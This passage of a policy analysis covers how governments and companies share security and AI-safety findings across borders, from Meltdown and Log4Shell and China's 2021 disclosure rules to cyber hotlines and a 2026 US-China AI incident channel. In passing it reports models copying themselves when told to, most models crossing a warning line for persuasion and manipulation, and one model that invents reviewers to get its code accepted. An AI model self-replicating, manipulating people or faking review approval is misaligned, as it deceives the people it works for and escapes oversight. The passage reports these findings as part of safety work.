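Chinese researchers test American models too, and some of their results have been alarming. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two open-weight models, the American company Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, tools to act as agents and told them to make working copies of themselves. Llama succeeded in half of its trials and Qwen in 90%. Copying files on a computer that already holds them is much easier than escaping from a company's servers, so the title overstates the result. But the researchers treated the two countries' models alike and called for international cooperation.

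Shanghai AI Laboratory ran a similar but larger study in July 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which tested American and Chinese models for risks including hacking, deception and help with biological weapons. The study used a framework that the laboratory had written with Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. For each risk, the framework sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable danger. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. Concordia AI also runs a public website that tracks the risks of leading models from China, the United States and Europe.

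The Fudan and Shanghai researchers published their results openly in English, so American developers could read them at the same time as everyone else. CAISI's findings also reached the Chinese public through open publication. It isn't clear whether either team contacted an American company first. Open publication did little harm here because neither paper contained much that criminals could use. It would be dangerous to publish a working method of getting weapons advice out of a closed American model, and the developer could block that method if told about it first.

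A Chinese evaluator would have trouble reporting such a method privately. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from its services. An evaluator in Shanghai may have to break a company's terms to test its model, and then admit doing so to report what it found. American developers could reduce the problem by promising not to punish anyone who reports a serious danger in good faith.

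Chinese evaluators also can't find out what the strongest American models are capable of. CAISI and AISI test versions with the safeguards switched off, while an outsider using the public service faces all the filters, so a low hacking score may only show that the filters work. Mythos 5.1 was not even on public sale. CAISI can download almost any leading Chinese model and test it for dangers itself, but Beijing has to rely largely on what American companies and the American and British governments choose to publish about the most capable American models.

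## Who was told first about Meltdown and Log4Shell

American companies sometimes leave their own government uninformed too. In 2017 Intel spent months preparing repairs for serious flaws in its processors. During that time it reportedly told the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba about the flaws, but not the US government. Four years later an Alibaba engineer found a flaw in Log4j, free software that runs inside millions of systems, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry learned of the flaw 19 days after the foundation did, and reportedly suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business. Intel and the engineer had both largely followed coordinated disclosure, which has rules for dealing with a product's maker but not for when to tell governments.

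### Seven months of secrecy

A modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions come next and carrying them out early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. A malicious program can infer what the processor loaded by timing how quickly different pieces of data come back. Meltdown used this technique to let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system, and Spectre used it to make other programs leak their data. Reuters (2018) reported that Meltdown mainly affected Intel chips, while Spectre affected nearly every modern computing device. The attacks were a serious risk for cloud companies because they run programs from many customers on the same machine.

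Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported the flaws to the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. Other researchers, including a team at Graz University of Technology in Austria, found them independently. Google extended Project Zero's usual 90-day disclosure deadline twice, finally to 9 January 2018.

That is a long time to keep a secret that several teams had discovered separately, since an intelligence service could have discovered it too. But the repair was unusually hard. Nobody could replace the world's processors, so the makers of operating systems had to change how their software protects memory, and the chip companies had to write updates. Some of these repairs were faulty. Intel said on 11 January that they were making its older chips restart more often, and later that month it asked customers to stop using the faulty updates.

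Intel would not name the companies it had warned, but Digital Trends listed Microsoft, Amazon, Lenovo and Alibaba among them. People familiar with the matter and some of the companies involved said Chinese firms knew before Washington, according to Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*. Lenovo was one of the world's largest computer makers and Alibaba ran a large cloud service, so both needed to have repairs ready by the day the flaws were made public. Intel seems to have picked companies by how much they could help with the repair, and the US government could not help much. Smaller cloud companies got no early warning either, according to The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018), so they had to start work at the same time as the attackers.

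The Department of Homeland Security, which helps defend civilian government networks, said it "certainly would have liked to have been notified". An early warning would have let it prepare federal agencies for the updates and advise on which foreign firms should know. There is also a case for leaving governments out. Intelligence agencies, including American ones, collect flaws so they can break into computers. In May 2017, a few weeks before Horn's report, the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world using an attack tool that had leaked from the NSA. There is no sign that Intel was thinking of this, but a company that knew of a flaw in most of the world's computers could reasonably hesitate to tell any government.

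Nobody has shown that the Chinese government learned of the flaws early, and Fox Business reported that researchers knew of no misuse. Lenovo said a non-disclosure agreement covered the information, according to Slashdot's *Intel Told Chinese Firms of Meltdown Flaws Before the US Government*, and Alibaba dismissed the suggestion that it had passed anything on. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, thought Beijing almost certainly knew. This was an informed guess, but a non-disclosure agreement would not have stopped a government from reading its companies' email.

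### How the secret came out, and what Congress asked

The repair work revealed the flaws early. Programmers work in public on Linux, the free operating system that runs most cloud servers, and in late 2017 outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change to how it protects memory. On 26 December, an AMD engineer explained in a public message why AMD's chips didn't need the change, which gave readers a good idea of where to look for the flaws. The Register published the story on 2 January, a week before the planned disclosure, and Intel confirmed the flaws the next day.

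Intel said it had planned to brief the US government before 9 January but that the story had come out too soon. If so, Intel had meant to give its home government at most a week's warning after a seven-month embargo.

On 24 January the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Intel and six other technology companies. It asked why they had imposed an embargo, when they had told the government's cyber emergency team, and whether they had considered the effect on companies they left out. Intel replied that it had not told officials because it had seen no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws. Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google had found the flaws, had left the chipmakers to decide whether to tell governments.

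At a Senate hearing that July, an executive from Arm said her company had also notified customers in China. Senators complained about who had been told first, but Congress did not require chipmakers to warn the government about flaws.

### An engineer at Alibaba

Log4j keeps records of what happens inside a program, such as failed attempts to log in. In 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a feature that let Log4j fetch information from other computers while writing a record. An attacker could type specially written text into, say, a login form. When Log4j recorded the text, it would fetch the attacker's code and run it. American government analysts gave the flaw, which became known as Log4Shell, the maximum severity score of 10.

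Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team found Log4Shell, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese authorities suspend deal with Alibaba for failing to report Log4j flaw*. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) gives the fullest record of what followed. It was the first inquiry by the board, which the US government had set up to study major cyber incidents.

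| Date in 2021 | What happened | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | The engineer emails the Apache Software Foundation a description of the flaw and code that demonstrates it | 0 |
| 29 November | Apache begins reviewing a fix in public | 5 |
| 1 December | Earliest known use of the flaw, apparently somebody testing the engineer's demonstration | 7 |
| 6 December | Apache posts a trial version of the repaired software | 12 |
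| 9 December | BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posts about the flaw on the messaging service WeChat, and the engineer alerts Apache | 15 |
| 10 December | Apache releases the upgrade, and the US cyber agency CISA tells users to install it | 16 |
| 13 December | Alibaba telephones China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | 19 |

Apache decided that an embargo would be impractical because so many people used Log4j. It had no list of users to warn, and many organisations didn't know that software they had bought contained Log4j. As with Meltdown, the public repair work probably revealed the flaw. BoundaryX analysed the trial version in its post, so the Board thought the company might have found the flaw there, but could not confirm this.

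Within five days of the post, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit the flaw. One American government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks. The Board did not learn of any significant attacks on critical infrastructure, but it warned that many organisations kept no record of such attacks.

Neither government seems to have had an early warning. The Board's timeline includes no notice to American officials before the WeChat post, and China says its ministry heard three days after the upgrade came out. The Board also searched classified and unclassified material and found no sign that Chinese or other hackers had used the flaw before 9 December, apart from the apparent testing at the start of December.

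From 22 December, newspapers reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership that shares information about cyber threats, because the company had reported the flaw too late, and that the ministry would reconsider after six months. The Board asked the Chinese government about this, and an embassy attaché gave a spoken statement but would not answer follow-up questions. The attaché called Alibaba's discovery and its report to the software's provider "worthy of recognition" and did not mention a penalty. The evidence for the suspension therefore comes from press reports, and the Board could not verify the reason for it. The Board judged that the engineer had acted responsibly and worried that punishing Alibaba would discourage other researchers from doing the same.

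### The Chinese rules of September 2021

The rules that Alibaba had supposedly broken had been in force for less than three months. The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued them in July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September. The table combines the article numbers from The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* and the Board's review with the fuller summary by two lawyers, Duan and Xie, in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*.

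| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 7(2) | The maker of a product must report a flaw in it to the industry ministry within two days |
| 9(1) | Finders must not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, unless they assess it jointly with the maker and report to both ministries, which then control publication |
| 9(3) | Nobody may exaggerate the danger of a flaw or use it for extortion |
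| 9(4) | Nobody may publish tools made for attacking networks through a flaw |
| 9(6) | Nobody may publish flaws during "major national events" without the police ministry's consent |
| 9(7) | Nobody may give unpublished details to people or organisations overseas, except the product's maker |

Several of these clauses turn common courtesies among security researchers into law. The requirement to report within two days is different, because the ministry may learn of a flaw long before a patch exists. A maker that breaks the rules and refuses to correct the breach, or causes serious harm by it, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about US$8,000 to US$77,000 at the time). That is a small sum for a company of Alibaba's size, so losing an official partnership was probably the greater punishment.

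Alibaba may not have broken the rules, because it did not make Log4j. The Board reasoned that the two-day duty would have covered Alibaba's own products that contained Log4j, so its call to the ministry was 17 days late. On that reading, Alibaba also had to tell Apache, since Duan and Xie write that makers must notify the supplier of a faulty component. Article 9(7) also allowed the email to Apache, because Apache made Log4j. Any mistake Alibaba made was therefore in calling the ministry late.

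American accounts often describe the rules as stricter than this. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) says that companies and researchers had to submit every flaw they discovered to the government. According to Duan and Xie, the rules only encourage people to report flaws in products they did not make. The difference is often small in practice, because an independent researcher who wants a flaw fixed has to tell the maker, and a maker that does business in China must then tell the ministry. But Apache is an American charity that gives its software away, and the government may not learn of a flaw in the software of a maker like that unless the finder volunteers the information.

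Article 9(7) matters more for cooperation between countries. Until a flaw is public, a Chinese researcher may warn the foreign company whose product is faulty, but not a foreign government, a neutral coordinator abroad or another foreign company with the same problem. With a flaw like Spectre, which affected several companies' chips, the researcher could presumably tell each chip designer, but not Amazon or Microsoft in their role as cloud companies.

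Beijing's stated aims were to get flaws fixed quickly and to prevent data from leaking abroad, according to The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*. A government that learns of a flaw early can help its hospitals and power companies prepare, which is what Homeland Security had wanted in 2018. Katie Moussouris, who helped pioneer programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, told The Record that her biggest worry was other countries copying the two-day rule. Each government would then hold a collection of unpatched flaws that rival spies could steal. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, treats the rule as still in force, but describes the duty as falling on network operators instead of product makers.

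### Where the reports go

Foreign governments mostly worry about who else in China reads the reports. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, used official notices and membership lists to trace where the reports go. Under the rules, the industry ministry shares them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national cyber emergency team. CNCERT/CC gives partner organisations access to its own database. These partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service; a security company that has worked for the army; and a university centre that studies both attack and defence.

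This is good evidence that organisations involved in hacking can see the reports, but it is an inference that they use them to attack people. Cary and Del Rosso argue that such organisations "would be negligent" not to, and point to a Microsoft report that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, which are flaws that have no patch yet. Microsoft called the new rules a "likely" cause, and Cary and Del Rosso concede that less than a year of data is not enough to establish a trend. They do not trace any particular attack to a company's report to the ministry.

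Their evidence about missing warnings is suggestive too. CNCERT/CC used to publish a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. In 2022 it published ten. Cary and Del Rosso reason that if the ministry had been passing reports on to manufacturers, the manufacturers would have issued patches and the flaws would have appeared in the database. One foreign manufacturer said it was sending its own flaws to the ministry and getting nothing back, while reports from China had dropped sharply. But researchers may also have found or reported fewer flaws once a mistake could bring a fine. This chilling effect, which the Cyber Safety Review Board feared, would explain the same figures even if nobody was hoarding flaws.

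The study's most quoted numbers describe a separate, voluntary system, a database run by the Ministry of State Security. By 2023, 151 security companies had signed up to it. Because outsiders cannot count the actual submissions, Cary and Del Rosso used the membership requirements to calculate that these companies together supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that leaked chats from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, suggest another route, in which flaws from a Chinese hacking contest reached the police ministry. None of this proves what happens to a report under the two-day rule, but it makes the suspicion more believable.

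In an interview with The Record, Cary compared the system to making American companies report flaws to CISA and then telling the CIA and the NSA to become partners in CISA's database. Cary and Del Rosso accept in their study that China's system may also help defenders. If security companies can see the reports, they can write rules to detect attacks before a patch exists, but Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have that access.

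### Microsoft narrows its warnings

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft tells security companies about flaws in its software before it releases patches. The companies use the details to update their own products, which gives some protection to customers who are slow to install patches. In 2025 at least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme. They had been receiving the details at least 24 hours before the public, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

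That July, hackers attacked organisations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. The timing cast suspicion on MAPP. Microsoft had told members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and it first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July, according to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. It released a patch the next day that only partly fixed the flaws. Microsoft issued an emergency update on 20 July, after reports that hackers had broken into American government agencies, universities and energy companies, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025).

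Microsoft blamed Beijing for at least some of the attacks, and Beijing denied involvement. Several experts suspected that a MAPP member had misused the warnings. The timing supports that suspicion, but there are other explanations. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, so skilled hackers knew there was a weakness to look for. ProPublica found that Microsoft engineers in China had maintained SharePoint for years, although that doesn't show that any of them leaked anything. In August Microsoft would not discuss the state of its investigation.

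Microsoft had already changed the programme in July. The new limits apply to members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", a spokesman said in Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those members would no longer receive proof-of-concept code, which shows how an attack works. They would instead get "a more general written description" at the same time as the patch, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. According to Microsoft's own description of the programme, however, these members get general information six hours before a release, while others hear 24 hours or as much as five days ahead.

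After an earlier leak, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced the removal of one Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. The 2025 change instead restricts companies because of the law they are subject to, whether or not they have leaked anything. This is hard on honest members and their customers, who now get protection later. The Chinese rules also may not require a security company to report what Microsoft tells it, since the duty to report within two days falls on a product's maker. But Microsoft could not be sure how the ministry would read the rules, and Alibaba had apparently been punished over a product it didn't make.

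### How much of this applies to AI

The Chinese rules may already apply to some AI findings, because they cover flaws in software and the agent programs built around a model are ordinary software. If AISI told Z.ai about a flaw in such a program, Z.ai would probably have to tell the ministry within two days. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory found a similar flaw in an Anthropic product, it could tell Anthropic but not AISI or CAISI. It is less clear whether the rules cover a jailbreak or a model's tendency to lie, but a cautious Chinese lawyer would probably advise treating both as covered. Chinese evaluators could therefore join an international procedure much more easily if it began by notifying the developer rather than a foreign institute.

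AI developers have the same reasons as Intel to tell business partners before governments. Cloud companies host many of their models and can help block an attack, while officials mostly ask questions. An evaluator that relies on the developer to inform the home government, as Google relied on the chipmakers, may later find that nobody did. The evaluator and the developer could agree in advance who will inform the government and when. They also need a plan for an early leak, since news of Meltdown came out before Intel's planned briefing.

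Repairs to closed models should be less likely to reveal the flaw. Intel's partners had to change Linux in public, whereas OpenAI can add a filter on its own servers without showing anybody the code. Open-weight models are closer to Log4j. Their developers have no complete list of users, so they can't quietly warn everybody, and an embargo would often be impractical, as Apache decided it was for Log4j.

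Security flaws and dangerous model behaviours differ most in how useful they are to a spy. Anybody who knew how Meltdown worked could read other people's secrets, so telling each extra company or government early was risky. Sharing a working jailbreak carries a similar risk. But a foreign intelligence service gains little from learning that Mythos 5 invents reviewers to get its code accepted, while a programmer who knows this can be more careful. An evaluator could borrow Microsoft's compromise by quickly giving other governments a written description of the behaviour and sharing the prompts and transcripts only with the developer.

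## Hotlines and contact lists for cyber incidents

OpenAI's warning about the Medicare break-in sat unread for almost 36 hours because the company sent it to a public inbox. Governments have tried to avoid this problem among themselves by agreeing in advance who will answer. The United States arranged channels for cyber incidents with Russia in 2013 and with China in 2015, and the United Nations opened a worldwide directory of contacts in 2024. The two American hotlines have carried few known messages, but technical staff routinely warn foreign colleagues about attacks without involving a minister.

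### The three links with Russia

In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three links, according to the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*:

- The two countries' computer emergency teams would regularly exchange technical signs of malware that seemed to come from each other's territory.
- Formal questions about serious incidents would go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two sides had linked in 1987. The US State Department and the Russian defence ministry staff them around the clock.
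- In a crisis, the White House cybersecurity coordinator could speak directly to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

The two governments also created a working group on cyber threats within a larger joint commission. The group had less than a year to produce results, because the United States suspended the commission in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea.

The United States first used the nuclear-risk link for a cyber incident on 31 October 2016, eight days before its presidential election. Its intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia was behind the theft and release of emails from American political organisations. In the message, part of which NBC Philadelphia published, the United States warned that the law of armed conflict applied in cyberspace and that it would hold Russia to that law.

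The Senate Intelligence Committee later learned of eight messages, four from each side. Only three had any substance. The United States sent its warning, followed by technical details of the hacking. Russia denied any connection and said it had been a victim of some of the same activity.

The link worked, and someone in Moscow replied. But Washington used it to repeat an accusation, although the two governments had set it up for asking questions before a misunderstanding escalated. Washington had publicly blamed Russia 24 days earlier, and Obama had confronted Putin in person in September.

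American officials also gave different reasons for using the link. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the committee that using it was not an escalation. She said the Russians often complained that Washington ignored official channels, and this time it had used one. But according to Lawfare, another official said "the fact that we used this channel was part of the messaging". Both explanations may be true, but if using the link is itself a threat, Moscow has reason to be suspicious of the next message, even if it is only a question.

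Rice thought the American warnings might have deterred Russia from doing more, though she could not be sure. The administration gave at least five warnings, so it is impossible to tell how much the hotline contributed.

The two countries tried again in June 2021, when Putin and President Joe Biden agreed to start regular talks on cybersecurity. *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*, from the Moscow think tank PIR Center, counts this as their third attempt in a decade. Putin claimed that Russia had answered every official American request about cyber incidents while Washington had ignored Russia's. He said Russia had received 10 requests in 2020 and sent 45. Outsiders can't check those figures, but the figures suggest that officials were still exchanging requests while relations were poor.

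The new talks had one visible result, in January 2022, when Russia's security service, the FSB, arrested members of REvil, a criminal gang that locked companies' files and demanded ransoms. The FSB said it had acted at Washington's request. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and in April a Russian official said the Americans had closed the channel.

### The hotline with China

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached a cybersecurity agreement in September 2015, after hackers had stolen the personnel records of millions of American government workers. Each country promised to respond promptly when the other asked for help with a cybercrime investigation, and not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Ministers would meet twice a year, and officials could use a hotline to escalate problems with these requests. The hotline was therefore more a way to resolve problems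 with police cooperation than to warn of an emergency.

Ministers met three times by the end of 2016. The Trump administration replaced these meetings with a new dialogue, which met in October 2017, and both sides promised to keep the hotline. There is no public sign that the dialogue met again or that anybody used the hotline in a serious incident. In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese hackers and accused Beijing of breaking its promise about trade secrets. After that, any American call about hacking would have sounded like another charge of bad faith. Instead, American officials reportedly raised Chinese intrusions into power and water systems at a meeting in Geneva in 2024. The AI incident channel the two governments agreed on in 2026 therefore has little successful practice to build on.

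### Teams that deal directly with each other

Most countries have a national incident response team, often called a CERT or CSIRT, which helps organisations deal with cyberattacks. If the Japanese team sees computers in Brazil flooding a Japanese bank with traffic, it can send the Brazilian team the computers' addresses and the times of the attack. The Brazilian team can then ask local internet companies to disconnect those computers. The teams can do this without deciding who is behind the attack.

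Many teams know each other through the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association that began in 1990, after early internet worms had shown how hard it was for teams to reach one another. It has hundreds of company and national teams as members, in more than 100 countries. Existing members must sponsor a new team before it can join. FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how widely a recipient may share a message. The labels range from red, for only the people addressed, to clear, for anybody. AI evaluators could use the same labels for their findings.

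Estonia benefited from this kind of contact in 2007, when floods of traffic knocked its banks, newspapers and government websites offline. Foreign response teams, including Finland's and Germany's, helped its national team. Some well-known network engineers who happened to be in Tallinn for a conference vouched for the team's head to operators abroad, who then blocked the attacking computers. Estonia also formally asked Russia for legal assistance, but Russia refused.

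Sanctions have since damaged this network. In 2019 FIRST suspended Huawei's team after the American government put the Chinese company on the Entity List, which now also includes Z.ai. FIRST is an American organisation, so sharing unpublished technical details with Huawei could have broken export rules. The suspension did not cover China's national team, CNCERT/CC, which has had a cooperation agreement with the Japanese and South Korean teams since 2011.

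In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended every member team from Russia and Belarus. There was a case for this, because the FSB runs Russia's national centre for cyber incidents, and a description of a flaw sent there might well reach people who would exploit it. But criminals kept using Russian computers. Foreign teams can still email Russian teams, but they no longer meet their staff at FIRST's conferences, where teams build much of their trust in each other.

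### What governments promised in 2015

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. They are voluntary and non-binding, as Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025) notes. Three of the 11 norms concern warnings and requests for help:

- States should respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb such attacks from their own territory.
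- States should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies.
- States should not harm another state's authorised response teams or use their own teams for malicious activity.

A government can follow all of these norms without volunteering a warning. Australia could have asked the United States for help with the Medicare break-in only after learning of it, and a website of health statistics might not count as critical infrastructure anyway. The second norm also doesn't specify whom a finder should tell or when. Alibaba's engineer acted in the spirit of that norm when handling Log4Shell, but the company was reportedly punished.

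The third norm protects response teams so that other countries can trust them in an emergency, but it doesn't clearly forbid a team from passing what it learns to spies. Even if CNCERT/CC never attacks anyone, foreign teams will be careful about what they send it because Chinese intelligence has access to its database.

Guidance on the norms that another UN group added in 2021, recorded by the think tank interface, says that a government told of an attack coming from its territory should acknowledge the message, which does not mean agreeing with it. Nor does telling a government about such an attack imply that the government is responsible. The same understanding would help with AI findings. Britain could tell Washington that an American model had attacked someone without suggesting that the American government was at fault, and Washington could confirm receipt before deciding whether the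 test was any good.

### The UN directory

The same 2015 report proposed a directory of national contacts. States agreed to create it in 2022, and it opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states, according to Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026). Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) gives 116 states and nearly 300 contacts by February 2025. Growth then seems to have slowed, since the UN's disarmament chief still put the number at just over 115 states in July 2025.

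Most states list both a diplomat and a technical contact, according to *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025). The UN's disarmament office keeps the list of contacts on a password-protected website, but governments send the messages themselves by whatever route they agree on. The sender gives a name, describes the incident, says how urgent it is and proposes a secure way to continue. The recipient either answers at once or says when an answer will come.

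The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include the United States and Russia, has run a similar network for longer.

| | OSCE network | UN directory |
|---|---|---|
| States with a contact | All but one of 57 | About 120 of 193 by mid-2025 |
| Tests | Twice a year since 2016 | June and December 2024, then meant to be twice a year |
| Time allowed for a reply | 24 hours for a simple check, 48 for a complex exercise | 48 hours, or 24 in the first test by Dominioni's account |
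| Response | Good overall, with no public figure | 60–70% in 2024 |

If the UN's response rate applied to every country on the list, an urgent message to a UN member picked at random would have had about a 40% chance of a prompt reply. The actual chance could be higher, because many countries list more than one contact and people may take a real emergency more seriously than a test.

The UN held its first exercise for the contacts online in March 2025, simulating incidents across different time zones. The disarmament office also circulated a sample message template that spring, but Dominioni writes that states have yet to agree on a standard one. The working group that created the directory finished in July 2025, and a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, took over in 2026. States had called for regular tests and exercises to continue.

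Some states, including China and the Netherlands, also wanted the UN's agreed trust-building measures to include the disclosure of software flaws, but it was not among the final eight.

### Why some channels stayed in use

The OSCE does not track how often governments use its network, but some have described how they used it. Kazakhstan asked another country for information during an incident. The Czech Republic warned the other members about attacks on hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. Germany has shared details of major incidents since May 2022, including a 2023 attack on a company that ran computer systems for local councils. In each case, a government asked for help or described a threat that others might also face. The United States and Russia likewise had a shared interest in stopping the criminals arrested in the REvil case, but they had no such shared interest in 2016.

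A channel's purpose can also be too vague. Pleil observes that states haven't fully defined what the UN directory is for. The European Union sees it mainly as a way for a country to reach governments it has no existing contact with, according to EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026). Mexico and South Korea have suggested that measures like these could help with risks from AI, but an AI evaluator would still have to go through its own country's listed contact. The response team at the other end would know how to handle malicious code that a model had written, but might not know how to handle a test showing that the model lies.

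A hotline also needs someone to answer it. The nuclear-risk link depends on permanent offices that are always open, but the 2013 voice line depended on one White House post, which the Trump administration abolished in 2018. It isn't publicly clear who would have taken a call from Moscow after that. Small countries have too few officials to staff all the channels they have joined. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, a transcript from July 2026, Vanuatu's delegate said the same few officials often had to run the UN directory, a separate cybercrime network, regional arrangements and direct contact between response teams. A new channel only for AI would probably add to those officials' work.

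Regular practice seems to help. In 2015, only about 60% of OSCE members had named a contact. The organisation then tested the contacts, held yearly conferences and arranged visits between countries, including some on unfriendly terms. Nearly every member now takes part. Tonga's delegate told the July session that existing relationships had brought quick help when hackers attacked the country's health system in 2025. Argentina's delegate warned that test messages would not suffice unless governments trusted the directory enough to use it in a real incident.

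That trust is fragile because a question about an attack can easily sound like an accusation. In 2022 Russia proposed that the UN contacts stay politically neutral, keep in touch whatever the international situation and be exempt from sanctions, according to PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?*. This would have suited Russia, whose teams FIRST had suspended that March, but it was still reasonable, because a contact whom others are no longer allowed to speak to can't help in an emergency.

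Western governments have the opposite worry, that somebody will use the directory to harass them. France and Germany had raised the risk of misuse by early 2025. Australia told the July session that nobody should use requests to overwhelm another country's contacts. A government could send dozens of vague complaints and then announce that it had received no answer, much as Putin did in 2021.

An AI finding should be easier to raise than state hacking, because it usually concerns a company's product rather than something the other government has done. The sender can make it easier by naming the model and version, describing what happened and saying what the recipient could block. The sender should leave arguments about blame, or about whose AI industry is safer, for another occasion.

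## The United States and China agree on a channel for AI incidents

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. It would be their first channel meant for AI. Their 2015 cyber hotline has achieved little. By early December, neither government had announced that the new channel was working. They also had not said who would answer it, or whether an American evaluator could use it to report a finding about a Chinese model.

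### A poor start in Geneva

The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but they issued no joint statement and agreed on no project. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry.

Analysts disagree about what went wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, adds that the Chinese delegates hoped to get export controls lifted. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic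 Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* faults both teams because neither came from an institution that had both the ability to test advanced models and authority over them. The mismatch was probably less stark than the Brookings account suggests, because China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator also took part, although its foreign ministry led its side.

That August the governments agreed to hold a second round, but they did not formally discuss AI risks again for almost two years. In November 2024, however, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither leader made his affirmation conditional on the other's agreement, and they see this as a model for later understandings.

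### From Beijing to Washington

The talks revived after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organisations, none of them Chinese, and turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The White House made no matching announcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other".

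The official statements from May mention no signed accord. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that the leaders discussed the dialogue but did not formalise it then. Shortly before the September talks, both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. But they signed the document at a G20 meeting, and it was not a bilateral agreement about incidents.

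Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks of the Beijing summit, but they came after about four months. On 20 September he met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. The meeting came at an unpromising time, twelve days after three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's output. China called the accusation groundless.

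Xi's state visit ended on 25 September. That day, three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, wrote that the summit had finished without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its fact sheet a few hours later, and China's State Council published its own text on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
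|---|---|---|
| The talks | The countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The countries agreed on "the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

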